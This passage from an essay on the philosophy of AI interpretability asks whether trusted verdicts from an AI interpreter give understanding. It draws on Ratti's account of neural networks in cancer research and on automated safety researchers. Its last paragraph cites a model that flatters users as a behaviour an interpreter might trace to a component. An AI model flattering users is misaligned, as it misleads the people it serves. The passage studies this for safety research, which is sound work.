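A different objection is that reliable answers don't provide understanding. Suppose a trusted interpreter reports that a model is safe, and the developer then retrains the model to speak Welsh. With only the verdict, the developer would have to consult the interpreter again, but someone who understood why the model was safe might be able to tell whether the reason still held. Durán and Formanek can accept this because they aim to justify belief in results, and justified belief is enough for many decisions.

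Ratti makes a similar point about cancer research. Biologists can't turn a large neural network into an account of how a tumour develops, but they can use it to sort tumours into types and check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. The network's opacity is a problem only for explaining how tumours develop. Ratti also warns that a tool can change which goals scientists pursue, because biologists who depend on neural networks have a reason to value classification over explanation.

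AI safety researchers may face the same pressure. After another project with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that they are already practical for problems whose results can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving towards designing the right tests. Removing a bad behaviour is easy to grade once there is a test for it, whereas explaining the behaviour in a way people understand is much harder. But an AI interpreter can make part of its explanation testable. If it claims that one component causes a model to flatter users, a person can switch off that component and see whether the flattery stops, even if she could never have found the component herself.
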